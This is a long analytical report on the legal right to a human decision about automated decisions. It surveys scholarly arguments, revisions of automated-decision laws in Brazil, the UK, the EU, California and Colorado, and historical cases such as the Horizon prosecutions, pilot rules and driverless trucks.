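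Sparks and Jayaram (2022) argue in *Rule by Automation* that equality can be a reason to automate decisions. They hold that freedom and equality depend on the absence of domination and hierarchy, so a claimant who must please an official has neither. Automating the decision removes that official's discretion, but the agency's leaders and suppliers still have power over her through the system's rules. One change to those rules affects every claimant at once. Automation makes claimants freer only if they can see and contest those rules.

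Huq raises another concern, which grows as machines improve. Human decisions take money and time, which limits how often a government can use its power. Cheap and accurate software removes that limit. For example, if a human role in armed drone operations kept lethal strikes rarer without seriously harming the war effort, there might be an obligation to keep it. The same limit would do harm where the state is paying benefits. Huq therefore accepts this concern as a reason to involve humans in particular activities, but not as the basis for a general individual right to a human decision. He also doubts that individuals separately asking for human decisions could do much about the concentrated power of governments and large companies.

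Citizens can control whether their government automates decisions even if a person does not make each one. In 2018, under pressure from residents, Flint, Michigan, gave up a highly effective program for finding defective water pipes and went back to human judgment, finding them far less often. But the community had influenced how its government worked, which a right to individual review would not have achieved.

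### A right to a good machine or a right to a person

Huq's alternative is a right, enforceable in court, to a "well-calibrated machine decision". At a minimum, the system must not rely on flawed training data and must meet common standards of industry performance. He leaves the specific requirements of due process, privacy and equality to later work.

Under this right, the woman with the late form would have to sue over the software instead of explaining her illness to someone. She would need access to its error rates and probably an expert, so the right would be more practical for a regulator or a tenants' organisation than for her. Industry standards may also be low. Courts would have to choose between measures of fairness because, as Huq notes, the usual ways of equalising false positives between groups conflict with one another. The main advantage of the right he proposes is that one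 successful claim could correct thousands of decisions.

Shany argues that the right to a human decision is on its way to becoming an international human right. To qualify, it would have to belong to everyone, be inalienable, and impose duties on states, including a duty to protect people from companies. He observes that new human rights usually gain acceptance through moral claims, an analysis of the problem, and broad political support. He finds the first two in the documents that endorse this right. He says their drafters tend not to claim support across many nations, but he expects that to change.

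Several of the justifications he collects concern faults that engineers might fix, such as arbitrariness, discrimination and uncertain effects. A permanent right must rest instead on his justifications of dignity, participation and democratic legitimacy. His account still allows for better machines, since most human rights are not absolute and states may restrict them to protect other people. A state could therefore recognise the right and still require automation where a human decision would endanger others. It could also recognise Huq's right, because a person may want both a sound system and someone to turn to when that system fails.

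### Agency before, after and above the loop

Adams-Prassl concludes that the right to a human decision has failed to achieve any of its aims, from accuracy to dignity. He argues that the law should stop protecting human decisions as such and instead foster human agency, by giving people more ways to shape and contest automated decisions. In an interview for the Oxford Faculty of Law's *The algorithmic boss*, he says that a human in the loop "might be a good start" but often will not work.

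In the housing case, people could act before, after or above the loop without having to approve each result. Before the loop, they could debate whether anyone should lose a home over a late form, and which excuses should count. After it, the woman could take her hospital records to someone with the power to restore her subsidy. Above it, a supervisor could suspend the software after noticing that it was cutting off unusually many patients.

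Huq could easily accept the first and third of these arrangements, since they improve the system for everyone, but he would worry that the second would reintroduce the errors of individual review. Brennan-Marquez and Henderson would still object that no equal had judged her. The arrangements also depend on one another, because those who set the rules will not foresee every illness, appeals help only people who make them, and a supervisor who watches totals may never notice a single unusual case.

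According to the Oxford faculty, the EU's directive on platform work adopted several parts of a blueprint for regulating algorithmic management by Adam-Prassl's research team at Oxford, and gives new rights to 43 million gig workers. The directive provides for this kind of review and supervision but still follows the older approach of reserving some decisions, here suspensions and dismissals, to a person.

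## How general laws on automated decisions have been revised

Since 2018, Brazil, the United Kingdom, the EU, California and Colorado have reconsidered their general rules on automated decisions, usually because ministers or businesses thought them too costly. Four parts of such a rule can change separately: the trigger (which decisions it covers), the default (whether a firm may automate without meeting special conditions), the right to a review, and the duty to explain.

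### Brazil's missing reviewer

Brazil's General Data Protection Law of August 2018 allowed automated decisions, but Article 20 let anyone affected by a solely automated decision ask for a review "by a natural person". In December 2018, days before leaving office, President Michel Temer removed those words through a provisional measure, a decree that takes effect as law immediately but lapses unless Congress adopts it.

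Congress adopted the measure in 2019 but added a paragraph that again required a person to carry out the review. Regulations on this requirement would have taken account of the firm's size and the volume of data it processed, so a start-up might have had lighter duties than a large bank. President Jair Bolsonaro vetoed the paragraph in July 2019, and Congress let the veto stand. Bolsonaro argued in his veto message that the requirement would make many companies' business models unworkable, especially those of start-ups, and would interfere with lenders' analysis of credit risk, affecting the supply of credit and inflation.

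The argument that human review costs too much looks weak when people have to request it. If a lender refuses 100,000 applications a year and 2% of those applicants ask for human review, the 2,000 reviews, at 20 minutes each, would take about 670 hours, less than half of one clerk's working year. The cost would be much higher if most refused applicants asked, or if reviewers often approved people who then failed to repay.

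Under the remaining wording, a Brazilian bank can answer a request for review by running the application through software again. This may help an applicant who has corrected a mistake in her data, but not one whom the model assesses wrongly even with correct data. Firms must still describe their criteria and procedures on request, and if a firm withholds them as trade secrets, the data protection authority may audit the system for discrimination.

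In December 2024 the Senate passed a bill on AI, number 2338 of 2023, that would restore human review. The Senate's text gives people affected by high-risk systems the right to an explanation, to contest the result, and to human review that takes into account the context, the risk and the state of the technology. It covers recommendations and predictions as well as decisions, so a firm could not avoid it merely by having an employee sign the output. But the reference to the state of the technology could weaken the right over time, because a firm might argue that its software had become good enough to make human review unnecessary. The bill then went to the Chamber of Deputies, so the Senate's vote did not itself restore the right.

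### Britain lifts the ban

The UK kept Article 22 of the GDPR when it left the EU. In 2021 a government taskforce of three Conservative MPs recommended removing it, and the government consulted the public on the proposal. The data protection regulator, the ICO, agreed that the article was complicated but objected that abolishing the right to human review would not serve people's interests and would probably reduce trust in AI. Most respondents to the question also opposed removal, and the government dropped the proposal in 2022.

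Ministers then proposed to lift the ban but keep the safeguards. A Conservative bill to do this ran out of time before the 2024 election. The new Labour government put a very similar scheme into its own bill, which became the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025. The change, which both main parties had backed, took effect on 5 February 2026.

Under the old rule, a firm needed a contract, a law or explicit consent before it could make a significant decision by software alone. Now it needs only a lawful basis for using the data, as it would for any other processing. The firm can rely on its own legitimate interests if they outweigh the person's, but not on the new "recognised" legitimate interests, such as preventing crime, that the same act created. It must still offer safeguards, including access to a human.

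The treatment of credit agencies shows how much the default matters. The Austrian agency KSV1870 had to stop scoring a consumer for automated decisions because none of the three exceptions applied. A British agency in the same position could rely on its legitimate interests, even if a court held that its score was itself a decision. It would have to provide safeguards for the consumer but would not need permission.

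The old approach still applies to sensitive data. If a decision rests even partly on information about, for example, someone's health or ethnic origin, a firm may automate it only with explicit consent, or if the decision serves a substantial public interest and is either necessary for a contract or authorised by law. Many decisions about insurance and disability benefits will fall under this stricter rule because they depend on medical information.

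The act also made it harder, at least on paper, for firms to avoid triggering the rules, by writing "meaningful human involvement" into the statute. How much this adds depends on the regulator's guidance, which was still unfinished nine months after the new rules began. If the final version requires less than the draft, firms could avoid the safeguards as well as the ban.

British firms have kept their access to European data despite the change. In December 2025 the European Commission renewed its finding that the UK protects personal data to a standard essentially equivalent to the EU's, although the UK Parliament had already voted to lift the ban. By then the Commission was also trying to loosen the EU's own Article 22.

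### The EU argues over what is necessary

The Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to EU data laws, on 19 November 2025, according to the European Parliament's *The Digital Omnibus Regulation Proposal*. The Commission's plan for Article 22 appears in the Council of the European Union's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), a June draft of the member states' position that marks their changes to the Commission's text.

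The article gives people a right not to be subject to solely automated decisions, with exceptions for contract, law and consent. The Commission's proposed version would have stated instead that firms may make such decisions only in those three cases. The two versions permit and forbid nearly the same things, but courts tend to read exceptions to a right narrowly, and they would have less reason to read a list of permitted cases that way.

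The larger change concerned contracts. A firm may already automate a decision that is "necessary" for a contract, and the Commission would have applied this exception "regardless of whether the decision could be taken otherwise". European regulators' existing guidelines are stricter and do not treat automation as necessary if the firm has another effective and less intrusive way to reach the same goal. The regulators do accept that human involvement can be impractical when the volume is very large.

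If a small bank receives 30 loan applications a week, one clerk can read them all in ten hours at 20 minutes each. The bank would struggle to show under the guidelines that it needs software to decide alone, but the clerk's availability would not matter under the Commission's wording. The bank would still have to offer human intervention to an applicant who asked for it, because the Commission left that safeguard in place.

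The Commission presented the package as a simplification that would preserve existing protections. Most governments were less sure about Article 22, and the Council, where they negotiate, moved away from the new wording in early 2026. *Assessment of the first draft* (2026), by the digital rights network EDRi, welcomed the apparent removal of changes to the article's structure. In March, EDRi's *The Digital Omnibus* described the proposal to weaken Article 22 as "no longer present".

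The Council of the European Union's *Omnibus VII (Digital Omnibus)* (2026), an explanatory note from April, states that the second compromise preserved a prohibition on automated decisions with limited exemptions, as several governments had demanded. But the compromise put the point about contracts into recital 38, part of the preamble, under which a decision can count as necessary for a contract even if a human could also make it. Agence Europe's *Cyprus Presidency of EU Council presents revised proposal on simplification of GDPR* reported that the May version of the recital also affirmed the right not to be subject to automated processing.

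The June draft combines the two ideas. Article 22 again gives people a right, with exceptions for contract, law and consent, and keeps the duty to offer human intervention. Recital 38 explains that a firm may automate a decision even if a human could have made it. If several automated methods work equally well, the firm should choose the least intrusive one. This test compares automated methods only with each other, not with a human decision-maker.

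A recital cannot override an article, but it can influence how judges read an unclear word such as "necessary". In the *SCHUFA* case, the CJEU relied partly on the GDPR's preamble when it read "decision" broadly. It could use recital 38 to read "necessary" broadly too, and the small bank would then gain almost as much from the Council's text as from the Commission's. But the bank would have less certainty, because regulators could insist on a strict reading until a court decided. Some supporters of deeper reform expect regulators to do this. Truth on the Market's *EU Digital Omnibus Hands the Wheel to the Referee* (2026) warns that the authorities that interpreted the GDPR expansively would read new exemptions narrowly.

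Business groups thought the Council was giving up too much of the package. In BSA's *Joint Industry Statement*, a coalition of industry associations urged governments not to undermine the package's ambition. The Confederation of Swedish Enterprise (Svenskt Näringsliv) complained in *Rådet backar från förenkling av GDPR-regler* that the Council was taking a step in entirely the wrong direction.

On 7 October 2026 the member states' ambassadors failed to agree, but two weeks later they adopted a negotiating position, document 14756/26. Rijo (2026), in *EU Council agrees 4-month cookie re-ask wait for Digital Omnibus talks*, reports that the late changes strengthened protection for trade secrets and required a report on whether small companies' obligations are proportionate. The final bargaining was thus mostly about matters other than Article 22, so a late rewrite of that article is unlikely.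 Germany, Austria and Estonia voted against the position, according to Rudl (2026), in *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz*. Germany's known objections included the lack of an impact assessment and the rules on cookies, so its vote is not evidence of a dispute over automated decisions.

Negotiations on the final law cannot start until the European Parliament adopts its position, according to White in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*. Rudl expects Parliament to do so in February 2027. A joint draft report by two parliamentary committees largely preserved the safeguards on automated decisions, according to MLex's *Data intermediation, Data Act expanded in EU lawmakers' Digital Omnibus draft report* (2026). However, members have tabled more than 1,000 amendments to the package. Rijo reports that the privacy group noyb judged that 248 of the centre-right European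 People's Party's amendments would weaken privacy. That count covers amendments on the GDPR and the privacy rules for cookies, not just Article 22, so it is only a rough guide to how the party will vote on that article.

A less noticed change could affect how people find out why software refused them. The borrower in *SCHUFA* and the phone customer in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* both used the GDPR's right of access to ask how an agency had scored them. The Commission's proposal would let firms refuse or charge for access requests that abuse the right "for purposes other than the protection of their data". A lender might try to use this against a refused applicant who wants the information for a lawsuit. The Council's June draft instead requires the firm to show that the person intended to abuse the right, for example because she offered to withdraw the request in return for money. That wording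 would much better protect an applicant who only wants to contest her refusal.

### California narrows its rules before they apply

California's voters approved a ballot measure in November 2020 that required a new privacy agency to write rules on automated decisions, including a right to opt out. The agency began formal rulemaking in November 2024 with a broad draft. The draft covered profiling for behavioural advertising, software that replaced human decision-making, and software that "substantially facilitated" it, meaning that a person used the output as a key factor in a decision.

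Business groups objected to the cost, and some state legislators argued that the legislature, not the agency, should make AI policy. In April 2025, Governor Gavin Newsom asked the agency to scale back the rules. Alastair Mactaggart, a member of the agency's board who had led the campaign for the 2020 ballot measure, also thought the draft was too broad. Privacy groups and unions wanted to keep it. The agency removed advertising from the rules, along with the words about facilitating human decisions, and its board adopted the narrower version in July 2025.

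The change matters most when a person and a program decide together. Suppose a recruiter opens a job application that software has scored 40 out of 100, and rejects it mainly because of that score. The 2024 draft would have entitled the applicant to a notice, an explanation, and an opt-out or an appeal. Under the final rules, the applicant has none of these rights if the recruiter's part in the decision meets the agency's test of human involvement.

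California's broader draft would have regulated software that influences a human decision without replacing it. That version never took effect, so nobody in the state lost an existing right when it was dropped.

### Colorado keeps the appeal and drops the assessments

Colorado regulated software of that kind in its AI Act of May 2024, which covered systems that were a "substantial factor" in important decisions about jobs, loans, housing and similar matters. The Act required companies to take reasonable care to prevent algorithmic discrimination, run a risk management programme and assess each system's impact. After an adverse decision, they had to give reasons, let the person correct her data, and offer an appeal, with human review if technically feasible.

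Governor Jared Polis signed the act but urged legislators to revise it before it took effect. Technology companies and other businesses warned that compliance would be expensive and that the duty to prevent discrimination was unclear, while consumer and labour groups defended the law. In August 2025 the legislature postponed the act's start from February to June 2026. In May 2026 legislators replaced it with the narrower act that takes effect in January 2027.

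The new act drops the general duty of care and the required impact assessments. It still requires notice, an explanation after an adverse outcome, and human review on request, and it still applies when software materially influences a person's decision. A refused applicant therefore keeps most of the protections she could have used herself, but companies would no longer have to look for problems before refusing anyone, including patterns of discrimination that no single applicant can see.

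Human review is a poor substitute for that work. If a hiring program wrongly rejects 12% of qualified women and 6% of qualified men, a reviewer who reads one woman's file may see the mistake in her case, but only a comparison of the two groups can show that the program makes it twice as often for women. The state can still use existing anti-discrimination law against the employer, but only after finding that pattern.

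Colorado revised its law while the federal government was trying to stop states from regulating AI. In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a ten-year ban on enforcing most state laws on AI and "automated decision systems", which would have covered both Colorado's act and California's rules. The Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it that July. In December 2025 President Donald Trump signed an executive order in which he criticised Colorado's act by name, created a Justice Department task force to sue states over their AI laws, and threatened to withhold some broadband funding.

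An executive order cannot repeal a state statute, so its effect depends on lawsuits, funding and whether legislators yield to pressure. The order criticized Colorado's provisions on discrimination, and the legislature later dropped their central duty. This is consistent with federal pressure having worked, but local opposition might well have produced the same result, since Polis had asked for changes in 2024 and the legislature had already postponed the act before the order was issued. The legislature kept the provisions on human review, which the order had not criticized.

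### What each revision changed

The table scores each revision from the point of view of someone refused by software. The California row compares the 2024 draft with the final rules, and the two EU rows compare proposals with the law in force.

| Revision | Trigger | Default | Review right | Transparency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brazil, 2018 to 2019 | Same | Same: automation allowed | Weaker: reviewer need not be human | Same |
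| Brazil, Senate's AI bill against the 2019 law | Mixed: adds recommendations, but only for high-risk systems | Largely the same | Stronger: human review, with a qualification | Stronger |
| UK, 2025 act | Slightly stronger: human involvement must be meaningful | Weaker: allowed unless the data are sensitive | Largely the same | Slightly stronger |
| EU, Commission's proposal | Same | Weaker: wider contract exception | Same | Weaker: easier to refuse access requests |
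| EU, Council's June 2026 draft | Same | Slightly weaker: contract point in a recital | Same | Slightly weaker |
| California, draft to final rules | Weaker: omits software that only assists | Same: allowed, with an opt-out or appeal | Same where the rules apply | Same where the rules apply |
| Colorado, 2024 act to 2026 act | About the same | Weaker: no duty of care or impact assessment | Slightly stronger: review must be "meaningful" | About the same |

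None of these revisions repealed a general law on automated decisions without replacing it. The British government considered removing Article 22 but dropped the idea when the regulator and the public objected. Brazil weakened the review its law provides, and California narrowed the circumstances in which its rules apply. The UK and Colorado shifted from conditions that a firm must meet before it automates a decision to remedies for the affected person afterwards. The Commission's proposal would move the EU partway in the same direction, and the Council's draft would move it less far.

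The default of human decision-making was the easiest part to give up, perhaps because a firm has to pay for it in every case, but pays for a review only when someone asks. Politicians can also defend a right to appeal more easily than a ban, which stops a bank from using software even for applicants who would prefer a quick answer. The duty to explain also did well, because it leaves firms free to automate.

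Timing also seems to matter. Brazil's guarantee of a human reviewer, California's broad draft and Colorado's first act all disappeared before anyone could rely on them. Only the UK has so far removed a protection already in force, and it kept the part people use directly. Five jurisdictions are too few to establish a pattern, and choosing places that reopened their laws favours examples of loosening. South Korea, however, strengthened its protections through an amendment that took effect in March 2024 and gave people a right to refuse certain fully automated decisions or demand an explanation.

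When a law shifts to reviewing automated decisions after they are made, it preserves the preference for humans only if the reviewer must be human. A legislature can drop that requirement while keeping the right to a review, as Brazil did by deleting three words, *por pessoa natural* ("by a natural person").

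## Human requirements that gave way, and some that held

Brazil openly ended its guarantee of a human reviewer by deleting words from a statute. Requirements for a human that came under pressure from older kinds of automation have often ended less visibly. Lawmakers have let a machine count as the required human, exempted automated decisions from a check that applies to human decisions, and left courts to presume that computers work correctly. In one part of aviation, they have required the use of a machine.

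### A treaty that still requires a driver

The 1968 Vienna Convention on Road Traffic sets common traffic rules for its member countries, which include most of Europe but not the United States. Article 8 requires every moving vehicle to have a driver who can control it at all times.

The members have since amended the treaty twice to accommodate automation. The first amendment, in force since March 2016, allows driver-assistance systems that meet UN technical rules or that the driver can override or switch off. It still assumes that someone is in the driving seat, but the second amendment, Article 34 bis, does not. The driver requirement "is deemed to be satisfied" while a vehicle uses an automated driving system that complies with technical regulations and with national law on its operation, according to the text in the UK government's *Proposal of Amendment to Article 1 and New Article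 34 bis* (2021). *Amendment to Article 1 and new Article 34bis*, in the Dutch treaty database Verdragenbank, records that it took effect on 14 July 2022.

The sentence requiring a driver therefore remains in the treaty, and a country that wants human drivers can keep them, because the new article applies only where national rules allow automated driving systems. The United Nations explanatory memorandum describes this as a way for countries to permit automated driving on conditions acceptable to them. Countries can agree on such a compromise more easily than on a repeal.

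Australia's statutes on automated decisions use a similar fiction, but they name an official who counts as the decision-maker. Article 34 bis does not name anyone, so national law has to decide who is responsible for a crash. Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 makes a company responsible for how an authorised vehicle drives itself, and protects the person in the driving seat from prosecution for most driving offences while the vehicle is driving itself. Germany's 2021 law replaces a human in the loop with human oversight by requiring a "technical supervisor", a person who can switch the vehicle off remotely and approve unusual manoeuvres.

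Many technical rules were also written for vehicles with a driver, so amending the treaty was not enough. In 2026 the UN's forum for vehicle regulations adopted the first global regulation for fully driverless vehicles. It also amended about ninety existing regulations so they can apply to vehicles with automated driving systems, including future designs without a driver's controls, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles*. The EU, China, Japan and the United States were among those that endorsed the new regulation.

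### A signature required only if someone looks

In 1998 the US Congress wanted to stop tax agents from threatening unjustified penalties to make people settle. Section 6751(b) of the tax code therefore bars the Internal Revenue Service (IRS) from imposing a penalty unless the immediate supervisor of the person who first determined it has personally approved it in writing. The requirement exempts certain penalties for filing or paying late, and any penalty "automatically calculated through electronic means".

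The Tax Court explained the second exception in *Walquist v. Commissioner*, reproduced in Tax Notes' *Tax Court Upholds Deficiencies, Imposes Frivolous Argument Penalty* (2019). Craig and Maria Walquist reported about $94,000 of income for 2014 but subtracted almost $88,000 of it as a "Remand for Lawful Money Reduction", which does not exist in tax law. They also left out $1,215 of unemployment benefits. An IRS program compared their return with third-party records and calculated that they owed $13,832. Because the shortfall was above a statutory threshold, the program added a 20% penalty of $2,766 and sent them a letter. They did not reply, so five weeks later the program issued a formal notice, without any IRS examiner having reviewed the penalty.

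The court held that no supervisor had to approve the penalty, because a formula in the statute determined both whether it applied and how much it was. The judge added that a penalty no human had reviewed could hardly serve as a "bargaining chip", so the abuse that worried Congress could not occur.

That reasoning deals well with threats but less well with mistakes. The penalty does not apply to a taxpayer who had reasonable cause for the error, but the program has no information about her reasons. For penalties like this one, the exception has replaced a check on every case with human review on request. If the taxpayer replies to the first letter and disputes the penalty or the tax, the IRS manual requires an employee to consider her response and a supervisor to approve any penalty that remains. But nobody considers her reasons before the notice goes out if, for example, she was ill and never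 opened the letter.

Section 6751(b) also gives the IRS a reason to leave out an examiner who might have changed the result. When a program imposes the penalty alone, no signature is needed, but if an employee is involved, a second must approve the penalty. The National Taxpayer Advocate (2024), who represents taxpayers' interests within the IRS, reports that the agency imposes a significant majority of these penalties electronically because it is easier. Article 22 of the GDPR, by contrast, gives a bank a reason to add a clerk who has no effect on the decision.

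The incentive matters most for the negligence penalty, which also covers "careless, reckless, or intentional disregard" of the rules. A program can find missing income, but it cannot determine from the figures alone whether the taxpayer was careless. For years, the Advocate has asked Congress to require that an employee determine every negligence penalty and a supervisor approve it (for example, National Taxpayer Advocate, 2021).

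Even where a supervisor's signature is still required, it may come too late to serve its purpose. The Treasury finalised regulations on its timing in December 2024. The proposed version described in the Federal Register (2024) addressed penalties in notices that taxpayers can challenge in the Tax Court, and let the supervisor approve these at any time before the IRS mailed the notice. An agent could therefore mention the penalty throughout negotiations and get approval afterwards.

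### The duty to prove that a computer worked

Section 69 of the Police and Criminal Evidence Act 1984 required anyone relying on computer evidence in an English criminal case to show that nobody had used the computer improperly and that it had been working properly, or that any fault had not affected its output. Parliament repealed the section in 1999 on the Law Commission's recommendation, as Baroness Chakrabarti recounts in Parallel Parliament's *Victims and Courts Bill Debate* (2026). Courts have since presumed that a computer was operating correctly unless there is evidence to the contrary, according to the UK government's *Use of evidence generated by software in criminal proceedings* (2025).

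The repeal removed the need for a person to take responsibility for the machine's evidence, but judges and juries still reached the verdicts.

Prosecutions based on Horizon, the Post Office's accounting software, showed how hard the presumption can be to rebut. Suppose Horizon shows £20,000 missing from a village branch, and the Post Office prosecutes the subpostmistress who runs it. She knows she took nothing, but she needs evidence of a fault, and the records that might reveal one belong to the Post Office and to Fujitsu, which supplied the software. More than 900 subpostmasters were reportedly convicted of theft, fraud and false accounting on Horizon evidence between 1999 and 2015 (Mayer Brown, 2025). Parliament quashed the convictions by statute in May 2024.

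It is less clear how far the repeal caused these convictions. The UK government attributes them to deliberate failures to examine and disclose evidence, which a different presumption would not have prevented. *Proposed amendment to legal presumption about the reliability of computers*, published on Post Office Scandal, a journalist's website about the affair, says its author knows of no subpostmaster's case in which anyone quoted the presumption. The presumption could still have influenced what lawyers thought worth arguing.

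Section 69 was also a weak safeguard while it lasted. In 1993 the House of Lords held in *Shephard* that a store detective who knew how the shop's tills worked could give the necessary evidence about them. Subpostmasters say that faults in Capture, an earlier Post Office program, led to wrongful convictions in the 1990s, while the section was in force. According to Parallel Parliament, Lord Beamish told Parliament in March 2026 that there were fewer than 30 such cases, and that the first was going to the Court of Appeal, where the Post Office was opposing it. Testimony about Horizon did not necessarily help either. At Seema Misra's trial in 2010, a Fujitsu engineer gave evidence about the system, and the jury convicted her. A duty to produce a witness protects defendants only if the witness knows about the faults and discloses them.

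Four peers proposed restoring section 69 in February 2026. The justice minister, Baroness Levitt, accepted that the presumption can be an "enormous obstacle" for defendants, but warned that computer evidence now includes text messages, emails and medical records, and that requiring proof for all of it could bring the criminal courts to a standstill, according to Parallel Parliament's *All 5 Baroness Levitt contributions to the Victims and Courts Bill 2024-26*. She saw a stronger case for a rule limited to prosecutions that rest solely or mainly on a computer's output. The peers returned with a narrower amendment in March, but by then the minister preferred to act through the rules of criminal procedure.

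The Criminal Procedure Rule Committee, which writes those rules, took up the subject on 1 May, two days after the bill became law. Its *1 May 2026 minutes* (2026) record concern about the "potentially severe consequences" of requiring proof in every case. The committee approved draft rules for ministers to discuss with the peers. The drafts would promote compliance with existing law, including a section that requires proof that any information a person entered into the computer was accurate. Such proof would help against typing errors, but Horizon's main problem was the software. The committee's next amendments, *The Criminal Procedure (Amendment) (No. 2) Rules 2026* (2026), made in June, left the part on hearsay evidence unchanged.

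Restoring the old duty has become harder because computers are now so common. In 1984 a prosecutor might have had to account for one machine in an occasional case, but a single phone can now supply thousands of messages.

### Airspace that requires the autopilot

Aviation regulators have gone furthest, by requiring automation in certain airspace. Aircraft above 29,000 feet used to stay 2,000 feet apart vertically, because altimeters are less accurate in thin air. Between 1997 and 2005, regulators halved that distance over the North Atlantic, then Europe, then the United States. This added six cruising levels between 29,000 and 41,000 feet, so more aircraft could use the most fuel-efficient altitudes.

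To fly there, an aircraft needs accurate altimeters and an automatic system that can hold its altitude to within about 65 feet in calm air. If the system fails, the crew must tell the controllers, who move other traffic further away. The crew can therefore still hold altitude by hand, but with a larger safety margin.

Lobel cites this rule as a precedent for a duty to automate. Regulators could adopt it because they could measure its safety. They set a limit of five fatal accidents per billion flight hours from loss of vertical separation, and could check recorded altitude deviations, measured in feet, against it. The pilots also lost very little, since they kept their jobs and remained responsible for the flight.

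### The second pilot

The two-pilot rule for airliners has held so far, but an earlier requirement for a third crew member did not. Many jets once carried a flight engineer to monitor the engines and fuel. Manufacturers automated much of that work, and in 1981 a US presidential task force concluded that two people could safely fly the new generation of jets. Airlines then phased out flight engineers as they replaced their older jets.

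American rules still require at least two pilots on airline flights. In 2018 the House of Representatives passed a bill that included a provision to fund research into cargo aircraft flown by one pilot with support from the ground. Pilots' unions campaigned against the provision, and Congress left it out of the final act.

European manufacturers have proposed a more limited change. Long flights now carry three or four pilots so that two can always be at the controls. Under the proposal, one pilot would fly alone during the cruise while the other slept, so two pilots could cover a longer flight. The EU's aviation regulator, EASA, commissioned a study and concluded in 2025 that there was not enough evidence that this would be as safe, with current cockpits, as having two pilots on duty. The pilot flying alone might fall ill or fall asleep without anyone noticing, and nobody would check her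 work. A colleague woken in an emergency might need several minutes to think clearly. EASA's objection may not be permanent, because it is based on current cockpits and the agency plans to study more advanced ones.

Two-pilot crews have such a good safety record that it would be hard to show by experiment that single-pilot flying is as safe. Suppose the standard is one fatal accident in 10 million flights. If single-pilot aircraft flew n flights without a fatal accident, a regulator could be 95% confident only that their true rate was below about 3/n. Showing that they met the standard would therefore take about 30 million flights without a fatal accident, which is most of a year's airline traffic worldwide. Simulators and near misses provide evidence sooner, but regulators then have to trust that these predict real accidents.

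### Trucks without drivers

Before driverless trucks reached California's roads, the legislature twice tried to require a trained human operator in heavy self-driving trucks. Lobel writes that supporters of the first bill, Assembly Bill 316 of 2023, presented it both as a safety measure and as protection for the state's 60,000 truckers. It passed both houses by large majorities, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it, arguing that existing law already gave the state enough authority to regulate the vehicles. He vetoed a nearly identical bill in September 2024. In his message, he rejected the idea that California had to choose between protecting workers and leading in technology, and complained that the legislature had not accepted his proposed amendments.

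Even after the vetoes, driverless trucks stayed off California's roads because the state's motor vehicle department had its own rule against autonomous vehicles weighing 10,001 pounds or more. The department did not propose lifting that rule until April 2025. AB 33, a bill introduced for the 2025 session, again proposed the operator requirement for vehicles that deliver goods. A July 2025 bill in Congress would instead have stopped states from requiring a person in highly automated trucks that cross state lines.

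Texas has allowed vehicles without a human driver since 2017, and the company Aurora began driverless freight runs between Dallas and Houston in May 2025. Within weeks, Aurora put a person back in the driver's seat, although Texas law did not require one. Aurora said that it did not need the person for safety, but that Paccar, the truck's manufacturer, had asked for one because the vehicle contained prototype parts.

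So the operator bills are only a partial example of a human requirement that held. Unions had enough support to pass them but not to override the governor's veto, and a weight limit kept the trucks out in the meantime.

### What the cases have in common

| Requirement | Outcome | Is success easy to measure? | Who answers for a failure? | Organised workers with jobs at stake | Cost of a rare failure |
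|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Driver in every vehicle | Redefined | Yes, by crashes per mile | National law decides, often a company | Yes, among professional drivers | A few deaths |
| Supervisor's approval of tax penalties | Exemption | Partly: the sum, but not the excuse | The IRS | No | A wrong penalty, usually refundable |
| Proof that a computer worked | Replaced by a presumption | No | In practice, the defendant | No | A wrongful conviction |
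| Manual flying at close separation | Reversed | Yes, in feet | The airline and its crew | Yes, but no jobs lost | A collision |
| Second pilot | Held | Only over millions of flights | The airline and its crew | Yes | Hundreds of deaths |
| Operator in driverless trucks | Vetoed in California | Yes, by crashes per mile | Usually the company | Yes | A few deaths |

Measurement explains only part of why some human requirements gave way. It made the autopilot rule possible, and it helps the makers of driverless vehicles because ordinary crashes are frequent enough to compare within a few million miles. But section 69 disappeared although nobody could measure how often computer evidence was wrong. A lack of data protected human pilots because the law demanded evidence that the machine was at least as safe, but it protected machines that the law presumed to work.

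Removing the human is usually easier when it is clear who is liable. Legislators can stop requiring a driver once a company is liable for the driving, though Aurora's experience shows that a company that risks losses may keep a person anyway. The worst arrangement was Horizon's, in which the Post Office could recover the supposed losses from people wrongly accused because of its software.

Unions defended the second pilot and the truck operator, but had no comparable reason to defend a supervisor's signature or a certificate about a computer. The unions' influence is hard to separate from the harm an accident could do, because pilots can also argue that passengers' lives are at risk. Flight engineers also had unions, but they still lost once an official inquiry had accepted that a crew of two was enough.

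A highly publicized accident may strengthen a human requirement, though perhaps only briefly. After a Germanwings co-pilot locked out his captain in March 2015 and crashed the plane, killing all 150 people on board, EASA recommended that two people stay in the cockpit at all times. The following year it let airlines drop the practice if they had assessed the risks.

### How far this applies to judgments about people

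These six cases are well known partly because something dramatic happened in them, so they cannot show how often human requirements survive. They are more useful for showing the ways a legislature can automate decisions about benefits, loans or sentences.

Reversal is the least likely to carry over to judgments about people, because few of them have a measure of success that everyone accepts. Loan repayment comes close, but it can be observed only for people who received a loan.

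Exemptions from requirements for a human decision-maker extend easily to other decisions that follow a formula. Germany already allows fully automated administrative acts where officials have no discretion, much as the Tax Court did for the Walquists' penalty. But an agency may treat a decision that needs judgment as a formula because the formula is cheaper, as the Taxpayer Advocate fears with negligence. Even decisions under a simple rule are not always exempt, since Florida still required an officer to decide on each red-light ticket.

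A legislature could also redefine a human requirement without any evidence about the quality of decisions. It could keep the words "a decision by an official" in a statute and declare that approved software satisfies them, as Article 34 bis does for drivers. Vehicles at least have to meet technical standards first. Such standards are newer and harder to write for software that assesses people, so a legislature could make the declaration before they are in place.

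The presumption of reliability may be the most dangerous of these routes, because it can leave a human requirement in law while removing most of its effect. A tribunal member who must personally decide whether a claimant committed fraud has little left to decide if she must presume that the agency's software calculated the debt correctly. The claimant would be in much the same position as the subpostmasters, whose convictions also came one at a time, at an average of more than 50 a year, in separate courts, so that each could look like the case of one dishonest person. By contrast, the crash of an airliner with one pilot on duty would prompt an investigation within hours.

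Some people who make judgments about others, such as doctors and judges, are in a position more like that of pilots. They belong to organised professions, and a single bad error can make the news. A benefits officer who confirms thousands of small debts is more like the IRS examiner whose involvement the agency can avoid. The people she might have protected usually do not know one another.

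## What pushes the preference up or down as AI use grows

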